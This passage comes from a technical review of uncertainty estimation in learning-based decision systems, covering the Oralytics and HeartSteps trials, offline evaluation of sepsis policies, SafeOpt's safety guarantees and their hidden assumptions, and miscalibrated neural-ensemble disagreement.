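| 2 ± 0.8 | 99% | 90% of the time | Prompt |
| −3 ± 1 | 0.1% | 10% of the time | No prompt |

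In the first row, only Thompson sampling gathers data on whether prompts work. In the last row, it still sends some prompts even though, according to the model, they almost certainly do more harm than good. That is acceptable for a toothbrushing message but would not be for a drug dose.

The version in the trial replaced the yes-or-no count of helpful outcomes with a smooth curve to make the results easier to replicate. It still used uncertainty mainly to explore. The participants' safety depended on the messages being mild and on people and software monitoring for faults.

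### Crashes, blank schedules and late prompts

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this monitoring worked in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a similar trial. The researchers sorted possible faults by severity. The most serious category included far too many or too few prompts, and probabilities outside the agreed limits. Neither trial detected either fault. MiWaves checked for them automatically, while Oralytics staff checked by hand.

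For less serious faults, the Oralytics team had prepared three fallback procedures.

| Fault | What the system did |
|---|---|
| The app could not get a new schedule | It followed the last one it had received, which covered all of the person's remaining days |
| The software could not build a schedule | It sent each prompt with a probability of 50% |
| Data were missing or malformed | It stored them but left them out of the posterior update |

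The trial needed all three. The learning software went down twice for two days, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024. Each of the other listed faults affected one to five people. A separate error in saving data made seven participants' records unusable, leaving 72 participants for the analysis by Trella, Zhang and colleagues.

Staff found another fault when they noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but another program had sent blank schedules to some phones because it had not waited long enough for the algorithm's output. In MiWaves, the algorithm kept counting participants whom staff had removed for fraud, so one person received the option meant for another. The consequences were minor because the options were only messages, but the same mix-up could be serious if the system were choosing drug doses.

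Many prompts also came too late. The app sent them at brushing times that participants had reported before the trial, and these times never changed. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 mornings and evenings in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant brushed before the prompt arrived.

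The posterior does not show this kind of fault. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing if it arrives in time and nothing if it is late. With 47.6% of prompts late, the average gain would be about 5 seconds. More data would narrow the posterior around that figure without showing that better timing could almost double the gain.

### What Oralytics learned

Trella, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm had actually learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. They then compared the algorithm's predictions in these simulations with those from the real trial.

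The evidence was convincing in some situations. Prompts helped in the evening if the person had brushed poorly over the past week, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning if the person was already brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the real algorithm's estimates seemed to show with steadily increasing certainty that prompts helped people who brushed poorly in the morning. But the simulations in which prompts had no effect produced much the same pattern, so it was probably due to chance.

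This analysis tests whether the algorithm learned to predict the effect of a prompt. It does not show whether Oralytics improved anyone's dental health; Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis to a separate study.

A second, randomised trial was under way when Gullapalli and colleagues reported early results on timing in July 2026. In it, a Bayesian regression predicts each person's next brushing time and schedules the prompt at $\hat\mu-\alpha\hat\sigma$, the predicted time minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With $\alpha=1$ and a predicted time of 7:30, a person whose routine varies by 15 minutes would get the prompt at 7:15, and one whose routine varies by an hour would get it at 6:30. Uncertainty does make this system more cautious, but only about sending the prompt too late.

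The first 20 participants brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times they had reported themselves. Within one hour, the new method did worse, at 19% against 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gullapalli and colleagues give no results on brushing quality or dental health from the second trial.

### Walking and salt

HeartSteps v2, a phone app that encourages physical activity, uses a similar algorithm. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ten people with mildly high blood pressure during a 90-day trial. Up to five times a day, the software used Thompson sampling to decide whether to suggest a short walk, and it updated its posterior daily.

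Oralytics used one model for everyone, while HeartSteps gave each person their own weights, made up of a shared average and a personal deviation. Predictions for someone with little data stay close to the average, then move towards that person's own responses as data come in.

Fixed rules prevented badly timed suggestions. The app sent nothing if the person was already active, had been very active in the past two hours or had recently received another message. It also sent nothing without a working connection to the phone and watch. Only about 23% of the possible decision times passed these checks, and participants received an average of one suggestion every five days.

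People walked more in the half hour after the app sent a suggestion than when it sent none. But the algorithm chose when to send suggestions, so it may have picked moments when people would have walked more anyway. Tomkins and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not claim that the app improved health.

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, uses an app that can send a reminder when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that they could not measure salt intake at that moment, so the algorithm is rewarded if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. This reward is an uncertain measure of benefit. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and the algorithm would then send fewer reminders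 because they appear not to work. Gonzalez and colleagues accepted this because fewer messages also mean less annoyance. If stopping a treatment too early does harm, the same substitute reward could be dangerous, however well the model estimated its uncertainty.

### Sepsis policies tested on old records

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because trial and error could harm patients, researchers have trained policies for these decisions on the records of past patients. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to such a policy.

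Every hour, the policy chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. An ensemble of neural networks predicts how each choice would affect the patient's chance of survival. The recommendation also depends on what doctors usually do in similar cases, and gives less weight to treatments for which the networks' predictions differ. The predictions differed most for patients close to death, whose conditions are rare and varied in the records, so this measure of uncertainty did identify cases that call for caution.

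But the networks largely agreed on a recommendation that may be wrong. For patients who later died, the policy consistently recommended vasopressors as death approached. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The result hardly changed when the researchers required more of the networks to agree.

The policy might have found a better treatment, but Nanayakkara and colleagues offer another explanation. Families and doctors sometimes decide together to stop intensive treatment, and the training data did not include these decisions. All the networks were trained without this information, so their agreement does not make the policy's choice more trustworthy.

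### Why old records cannot prove a policy safe

Researchers often use importance sampling to estimate how well a policy would have done on past patients. The method gives each patient's record the weight

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment at hour $t$, and $b$ is the probability that the doctors would. Records that resemble the new policy's choices count for more, and records that it would never have produced count for nothing.

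This can make a terrible policy look good. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are stable, receive no treatment and survive. The other 100 are critically ill and receive treatment, and 40 of them die. A policy that never treats anyone matches only the records of the 900 stable patients, none of whom died, while 4% of all the doctors' patients died. No critically ill patient in the records went untreated, so the records can't show how such patients would fare under the policy. Nanayakkara and colleagues use this kind of policy to illustrate how the method can mislead.

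Even a sensible policy will fully match few patient records. If a policy that always makes a definite choice has an 80% chance of agreeing with the doctors each hour, independently of other hours, it will match a full 24-hour record about 0.5% of the time. Out of 10,000 patients, about 47 would remain, and a few more or fewer deaths among them could change the result.

Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, $b$, from the same incomplete records. The Oralytics algorithm set the probability of each prompt itself and kept both choices possible, which makes later analysis much more reliable. Doctors cannot ethically withhold treatment from critically ill patients at random to obtain comparable data.

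Penalizing uncertainty cannot fill in the missing outcomes. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the leading evaluation methods may fail to distinguish obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones. They do not claim that their policy would save more patients than doctors do.

They expect clinical trials will eventually be necessary, and they want critical-care specialists to agree first on how safe a system must be to enter one. Before a trial, the system could be tested on simulated patients. Hospitals could also run a policy in shadow mode, without following its advice, as engineers have proposed for cooling systems. Doctors could then review cases where they disagreed with the policy and look for obvious mistakes.

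## What do the mathematical safety guarantees assume?

SafeOpt tries a setting only if its predicted safety value, minus some multiple of the standard deviation, is at least 0. The safety proof needs a multiple $\beta_t$ that depends on the machine and changes from trial to trial. If $g(a)$ is the true safety value of setting $a$, the proof relies on a theorem of this form:

$$\Pr\Big[\,|g(a)-\mu_t(a)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(a)\ \text{ for all } a \text{ and all } t\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

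With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function stays within $\beta_t$ standard deviations of the predicted mean at every setting and after every trial. When it does, the pessimistic bound $\mu_t-\beta_t\sigma_t$ never exceeds the true value. Any setting whose pessimistic bound is at least 0 is then safe, and so is every trial the algorithm chooses.

Here $g$ is one fixed function, and the only randomness is in the measurement noise. If engineers repeated the whole search many times on the same machine with $\delta=0.01$, the true function would leave the band in at most 1% of the searches. An ordinary 95% interval from a Gaussian process is instead based on treating the machine as a random draw from the prior, and it covers only one setting at a time.

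Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the most commonly used formula for the multiple, which Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

- $B$ is an upper limit on the complexity of $g$, which the engineer must know in advance.
- $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise. For Gaussian noise, it is the standard deviation.
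- $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $t-1$ measurements could reveal about $g$, whichever settings the algorithm chose. It grows as the search goes on.
- $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. It has a mild effect, because reducing it from 5% to 0.1% only raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 6.9.

### What B measures

$B$ limits the norm of $g$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. This space contains the functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel. Each copy is a smooth bump centred on some setting $a_i$, with a positive or negative weight $\alpha_i$. For such a sum, the norm is

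$$\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(a_i,a_j)}.$$

A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. Functions that are taller or change more abruptly have larger norms. Suppose the safety value of the car's steering controller falls from 1 to −1 between two settings. With a squared-exponential kernel of height 1, the norm must be at least the value shown in the table.

| Distance over which the value falls | Smallest possible norm |
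|---|---|
| 3 length scales | 1.4 |
| 1 length scale | 2.3 |
| 0.5 length scales | 4.1 |
| 0.1 length scales | 20 |

An engineer may know roughly how fast the car can take a bend, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge like this into a numerical bound $B$ on it. The norm also depends on the kernel, so the same function needs a different $B$ if the kernel's length scale changes.

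### Which assumptions can engineers check?

| Assumption | What data can reveal |
|---|---|
| The norm of $g$ is at most $B$ | Whether $B$ is too low, but never whether it is high enough |
| The kernel and its length scale suit $g$ | A poor fit, but only near settings already tried |
| The noise averages out to zero and is no larger than $R$ | The scatter when engineers repeat a safe setting, but not a constant sensor error |
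| The starting setting is safe | Usually enough, from past operation |
| The machine does not change | Changes that have already happened, if engineers repeat old settings |

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains why measurements cannot confirm the norm bound $B$. We can compute the norm of the simplest function that fits the data, but the true function may have a larger norm. A narrow dip between two tested settings, for example, would raise the norm without changing any measurement.

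The noise assumption is easier to justify, but sensors can still violate it. A badly calibrated sensor, like the chiller sensor at one of BCOOLER's plants, gives nearly the same wrong value each time, so the spread of repeated measurements doesn't reveal the error.

The theorem also does not cover drift, such as that of the Los Alamos accelerator, because the proof assumes that $g$ does not change between trials.

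### Implementations without the guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt or its variants they know of replaced $\beta_t$ with something more convenient. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on the quadrotor, Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and another group used 4. The theoretical value is often so large that the algorithm can hardly explore, and $\gamma$ is awkward to compute. But the proof does not apply when $\beta_t$ is replaced with an arbitrary constant. Sebastian Trimpe, a co-author of this critique, had used the shortcut himself in GoSafe.

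To test whether the shortcut matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the true function stayed everywhere within a band of two standard deviations around the mean. On average, it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range, so this was partly a test of extrapolation, but the theorem requires the band to hold outside the measured part too.

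Leaving the band does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Where they computed $\beta_t$, they set $\delta$ to 1%. In the table, a final performance of 100% means the algorithm found the true maximum, and 0% means it ended at the safety limit.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
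|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiple of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed, $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed, $B=20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The paper's text emphasises the worst function's result with the constant multiple, which is 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The worst case is the right test of the guarantee, which must hold for every function that meets the assumptions. The average failure rate of about 4% better describes a typical function of this kind. With $B=2.5$, the average stays below the permitted 1%, but one function still fails in 13% of its runs.

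These are artificial functions with unsafe regions close to the starting point, so the percentages do not carry over to a quadrotor or an accelerator. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in real applications, but conclude that in practice it provides cautious behaviour rather than a hard guarantee. Engineers could adjust the constant until a machine stops failing, but a hard safety limit does not allow the failures that this tuning would involve.

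### Computing the multiple properly

Their most direct remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the algorithm and computes a valid $\beta_t$. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula applies only if the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance of at least 1. The newer formula also works for smaller variances, and it replaces $\gamma$ with a quantity that depends on the settings already tried:

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf K\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

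$\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and $\mathbf K$ contains the covariances among the tried settings. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the first trial measured a safety value of 1 with a noise variance of 0.01. With $\delta=0.01$, the second term is 3.7, and the safe set depends on $B$ as follows.

| Choice of multiple | Multiple | Reach of the safe set from the tested setting |
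|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0.46 length scales |
| Computed, $B=1$ | 4.7 | 0.18 length scales |
| Computed, $B=2$ | 5.7 | 0.14 length scales |
| Computed, $B=10$ | 13.7 | None |

With $B=10$, even the setting that has just been tested with a good result has a pessimistic bound of −0.37, so the algorithm would have to repeat that trial before it could try any other. This is probably why so many runs in the experiment never started, even with the correct $B$.

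Real-β-SafeOpt had no unsafe runs when it received the true norm, which nobody knows for a real machine. Choosing a very large bound $B$ on the norm as a precaution can prevent exploration, and engineers with no sense of the norm's size cannot easily judge what counts as very large.

A correct $B$ does not help if the length scale is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe in roughly one run out of ten. They report failures in 12.57% of all runs and 9.43% of runs on the worst function, but these figures can't both be right, because the worst function's failure rate can't be lower than the average. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference.

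### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It requires a Lipschitz bound $L$, which limits how much the safety value can change per unit of distance between settings, and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. If a trial at setting $a$ measures $y$, LoSBO adds every setting $a'$ to the safe set for which

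$$y-E-L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert\ge 0.$$

Suppose a trial of the car measures a clearance of 50 cm, the measurement is never off by more than $E = 5$ cm, and the clearance never changes by more than $L = 100$ cm per unit of steering gain. The true clearance is then at least 45 cm, so every setting within 0.45 units of the tested one is safe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this is certain, not just highly probable.

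LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which of the safe settings to try next, but not to determine which settings are safe. A wrong kernel or a small multiple can therefore make the search inefficient but not unsafe, and engineers can adjust both freely. In the experiment above, LoSBO used a multiple of 2, had no unsafe runs and achieved the best final performance.

Fiedler and colleagues gave every version in that experiment a value of $L$ calculated from the true function, with 10% added. An engineer could not calculate $L$ this way. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that finding $L$ is about as hard as finding $B$, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls it "not trivial". Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already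 have to be safe.

Still, $L$ has units that an engineer can interpret. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. This makes LoSBO the more practical choice where the machine responds smoothly and its designers understand it well.

It is much less useful if the response can change abruptly. If the clearance could fall by 100 cm within 0.01 units of steering gain, $L$ would be 10,000, and the same trial would certify only 0.0045 units in each direction. One steep region anywhere in the search range slows the search everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO will find the best setting it can safely reach, and they suspect it could fail to explore in unusual cases.

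Like SafeOpt, LoSBO checks a grid of settings, which limits it to a few dimensions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches the safe regions around past trials directly, without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions, again with $L$ taken from the function itself.

### Estimating B from data

Other researchers have kept SafeOpt's approach and tried to learn $B$ during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this under the assumption that the function lies in the kernel's space. According to Tokmak and colleagues, it guarantees the estimate of the norm but not the safety of the search that uses it. Their own method comes with a safety proof. After each trial, it updates $B$ in three steps:

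1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, and calculate the norm of each.
2. Discard up to about 8% of them, starting with the largest norms, and take the largest remaining norm as $B$.
3. Raise $B$ if a neural network's separate estimate is higher, and never let it fall below its previous value.

The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around past trials. A function often changes most abruptly where it becomes unsafe, so a single norm for the whole range can make the search too cautious in the smooth, safe part.

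Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too low for two of them. On a function with a norm of 5, their algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt missed the best setting with an assumed norm of 25 and made unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1. They also tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum, the kind of machine used to test GoSafe. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller improved considerably.

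The guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. With the values Tokmak and colleagues chose, it ensures, at a confidence level of 99%, a probability of only about 89% that the entire search is safe. It also assumes, unusually, that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. They admit that this amounts to a "sampling oracle" for nature and that it imposes a prior on the function. Users no longer have to guess $B$, but they must decide how to generate the random functions, for example how large the weights on the bumps can be.

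Wenzel and colleagues avoid that assumption, but for a different kind of problem. They evaluate a function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, calculate the norm of the simplest function that passes through the points. This norm grows towards the true norm at a rate given by theory, so they can estimate the true norm by extrapolation. In 16 tests where the true norm was known, the version meant to give an upper bound was never more than 0.6% too high. In one test it was too low, by less than 0.01%.

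This method requires exact measurements on a dense grid, including at settings that would be unsafe on a real machine. It suits functions that exist in software, such as a slow predictive controller that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, and the error stayed within the resulting limit at all 10,000 points they checked. The method does not yet cover the squared-exponential kernel, and the grid becomes too large beyond a few dimensions.

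Anyone running a search on real hardware therefore still has to choose $B$ by judgement. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the guarantees to other kinds of noise but still assumes that the norm is known.

### How many sampled models are enough?

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues that checks a policy in several sampled models, needs the same kind of assumptions about the car's dynamics. Each coordinate of the true dynamics must differ from the initial model by a function with norm at most $B$. At least one policy must also meet the cost limit, with a margin, in every model within $B$ prior standard deviations of the initial one. This is a much stronger requirement than having one safe setting.

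The proof works if at least one sampled model is close to the real car. "Close" means that its predictions are off by at most $\zeta$ for every coordinate, state and action. A policy that meets a slightly stricter limit in all the models then also meets the real limit, because one of those models is nearly correct. To make this happen with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples $M$ must satisfy

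$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions. The small-ball exponent $\phi(\zeta)$ is defined so that a random function from the prior, minus the prior mean, stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere with probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$. The term $B^2/2$ is needed because the sample must land near the true function, which may be far from the mean.

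With $B=2$, $\phi=3$, $\delta=0.05$ and one dimension, the formula gives each sample a chance of $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, of being close. The chance that no sample is close first falls below 5% at 444 samples. With more dimensions, a sample must be close in all of them, so the chances for each dimension multiply.

| State dimensions | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 444 |
| 2 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion |
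| 7, as for the race car | $4.8\times10^{15}$ |

The number of samples required also rises steeply with $B$. Fiedler and colleagues' test functions have a norm of 10, and with $B=10$ even a one-dimensional problem would require about $3\times10^{23}$ samples.

An exponent of 3 is generous as well. The safety margin that SBSRL subtracts from the cost limit is

$$\Delta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

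where $T$ is the number of steps in a run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. For one dimension, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires $\zeta=0.00001$. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the exponent must then be at least 11.7, which raises the requirement from 444 samples to at least 2.8 million.

Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments to match ActSafe's computing requirements. With $B=2$ and $\phi=3$, the formula guarantees only an 18% chance that 30 samples include a close one, even in one dimension. The theorem therefore does not explain why those runs stayed within the limits.

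A likely reason is that the proof assumes more than safety requires. It assumes a model that is nearly right everywhere, but a policy is also safe if at least one sampled model predicts a cost for it at least as high as its cost on the real system. Thirty varied samples may often include such a model, though nobody has proved this for these tasks.

Besides drawing each step independently, the program departed from the theory by discouraging violations with a fixed penalty instead of ruling them out. The simulations support this practical version of the algorithm, but the theorem applies to one that nobody could run on a system with many dimensions.

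### Why the proof does not cover neural ensembles

The proof does not hold for the larger simulations and the race car, which used five neural networks. Its confidence band relies on the formula for the Gaussian process's standard deviation, which the kernel and the RKHS norm connect to the largest possible error. The disagreement among five networks has no such connection to their error. It can change without any new evidence, as Young's linear model showed, so no multiple of it is known to bound the error.

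The sample count doesn't hold either, because it assumes that functions are drawn independently from a known prior that gives every neighbourhood of the true dynamics some minimum probability. The five networks instead come from training on largely the same data, and nobody knows the probability that this training produces a network within $\zeta$ of the real car's dynamics. Vignola and colleagues state that an ensemble may contain no such network.

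The proof does not apply to the networks on the car, even though a very wide network can behave like a Gaussian process. These networks have limited width, and the proof would still require a valid $B$ for the matching kernel. Training billions of them would not be enough either, because they could all make the same mistake.

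## When is a model confident and wrong?

Networks with the same design, trained on the same records, can agree closely on a wrong answer. Each network's error has a part that all of them share and a part of its own. Disagreement between the networks measures only the second part, and averaging their predictions cancels only that part.

Suppose each network's prediction of the car's clearance has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma=10$ cm, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two networks' errors. With $M$ networks,

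$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

| Correlation between errors | Networks | Standard deviation of the average's error | Standard deviation among the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.6 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9.5 cm | 3.2 cm |

If the networks' errors are independent, their disagreement overstates the error of their average, so the controller is more cautious than it needs to be. If the errors are strongly correlated, the disagreement is only a third of the error, and adding 95 more networks changes almost nothing.

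According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), systematic biases in reinforcement learning can make networks more alike during training, even if they start out independent. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks with different weights computed nearly the same function. Their predictions still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew, although none of these networks controlled a machine.

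Young proves that disagreement between networks can fall to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. Suppose networks learn from thousands of roads, half of which have poor grip when icy, and laps on dry asphalt don't reveal which half a road belongs to. Well-trained networks will all predict a 50% chance of poor grip on the next icy road. They agree exactly, even though one lap on the ice would show whether that road has poor grip. A filter based on disagreement alone would treat the 50% as ordinary randomness.

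### The right ranking on the wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this problem on real robot data. Singh used ten released 20-second recordings to test the model that Li, Krause and Hutter built for the walking robot ANYmal D. The model's five predictions come from separate output layers on top of one shared network.

Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step predictions, where 1 would mean exactly the same order and 0 no relation. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were a calibrated Gaussian standard deviation, 68% of errors would lie within it, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

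Part of the reason is that any two of the five predictors share 89% of their parameters. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back into all of them at every step, so the predicted paths never separate and their disagreement does not grow with the error. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Fully separate networks came closer to 68% but did not reach it. In Singh's own training runs, three separate networks reached 48% on 20 trajectories, compared with 42% for five predictors that shared most of their parameters.

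Li and colleagues use the disagreement as a penalty with an adjustable weight, and do not claim it is a calibrated interval. The weight could correct for a disagreement that was always too small by the same factor, but the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger to match one-step errors and 31 times larger to match errors over 100 steps. Singh trained no policies, so the study does not show how much harm this does.

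### Simulated trajectories that drift back to familiar states

Most of the models described so far predict physical quantities, such as positions and joint angles. A controller that works from camera images usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change. Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms, trains its policies entirely on such predictions.

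Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined whether disagreement still gives a warning in these models. They trained two versions of Dreamer's model on four simulated tasks, in which a cart had to swing up a pole and three simulated robots had to run or hop. Each version trained five times per task, for a million steps. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and its disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. The test then had four steps:

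1. For each trained model, pick the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. Call them familiar and unfamiliar.
2. From each state, run ten trajectories of 50 steps inside the model, with the learned policy choosing the actions.
3. Repeat the same actions in the true simulator.
4. Compare the body positions. An extra network translates the latent states into positions for this purpose.

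| Starting state | Disagreement over 50 steps | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level | Grows |

Berger and colleagues report these results as average curves, without a correlation coefficient. The curves show that disagreement identified unfamiliar starting states but did not track the error that built up afterwards.

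Their explanation is that the model pulls simulated trajectories towards states that were common in training. Suppose the car slides sideways towards the tyres, which rarely happens in the data. Each predicted state looks slightly more like normal driving than the last, and within a few steps the simulated car is driving down the track. By then the real car has hit the tyres, but all five networks agree about what comes next because they were trained on plenty of normal driving.

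The model also predicted too much reward on these trajectories. The familiar states seem to be largely those that a competent policy reaches, so predicted reward rises as the model's predictions drift towards them. The reward predictions were accurate when the model received a real image at every step.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran the physical-state ensemble from Infoprop on a simulated running robot. From unfamiliar states, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, so the disagreement could have triggered a stopping rule. This comparison covers only one task, and the evidence for the pull towards familiar states comes mainly from looking at plots of the best training run on each task. Berger and colleagues call the pull an observation, not a definitive finding. The growing gap between disagreement and error is better supported, since each curve is based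 on 500 trajectories. Berger and colleagues suspect that the structure of the latent model causes the problem. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not solve it.

### Further from the training data

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports correlations for other latent models, also on a simulated running robot. One group consisted of five separately trained predictors that shared a fixed image encoder. Vakalis tested this group on behaviour like a trained policy's and on random behaviour, which was further from the training data.

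| Model and test conditions | Rank correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| ANYmal D model, recorded walking (Singh) | 0.90 |
| Five image-based predictors, policy-like behaviour (Vakalis) | 0.68 |
| The same predictors, random behaviour (Vakalis) | 0.03 |
| TD-MPC2, mixed conditions (Vakalis) | 0.78 |
| LeWorldModel, mixed conditions (Vakalis) | 0.42 |

The studies measured error in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little, but the fall from 0.68 to 0.03 is a like-for-like comparison. At 0.03, rejecting the most uncertain half of the predictions would work hardly better than rejecting half at random. The fall occurred where a controller most needs reliable uncertainty estimates.

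Vakalis also found that predictions from these five models moved towards the training data, as Dreamer's did, but a stricter test planned in advance did not confirm this.

A model can describe the present correctly and still be wrong about what an action will do. Vakalis could read the robot's current speed from the representations of three LeWorldModel networks. But when the networks predicted how a change in motor commands would alter that speed five steps later, they did worse than a prediction of no change. BCOOLER's first networks, which ignored the plant's settings, had a similar fault.

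### How a search finds the errors

Good average calibration does not ensure that the action the controller chooses is safe. Suppose a filter passes only 0.1% of unsafe actions. That is strong protection if someone proposes a single action without consulting the model, but BCOOLER compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time. If a search covers 100,000 unsafe candidates, about 100 of them will pass.

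If 1,000 safe candidates also pass, only 9% of the remaining actions are unsafe. But the optimiser picks the action with the best score, and the unsafe actions may score best because running a plant closer to its limits often saves energy. The controller could then choose an unsafe action nearly every time, even though a test over all the unsafe candidates would show that the filter stopped 99.9% of them.

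A smaller search has the same problem. With 1,000 unsafe candidates and independent errors, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

Smith and Winkler described the general effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse: estimates for the options that people select are systematically too high (*Valuing Winners*, 2026). In theory, Bayesian inference corrects for this. Suppose the true values of 100 routes vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's scores add independent errors of the same size. On average, the top-scoring route will score about 3.5 points above the mean but be only 1.8 points better than it. A Bayesian controller given both standard deviations halves every score's distance from the mean. It therefore predicts that the winner is 1.8 points better than the mean, which is right on average even after the selection.

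The correction depends on the prior. If the designer assumed that the routes' true values vary by 3 points, the controller would predict 3.2. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states that an average over the posterior reliably estimates performance if the assumed family of models and the prior are valid.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of selection with a fixed image-based model of a simulated robot in a maze. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight candidate action sequences from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's predictions. The errors in the table are squared distances from a target in latent space.

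| Source of the candidates | Average overoptimism | Rank correlation between predicted and actual error | Actual error of the candidate the model preferred |
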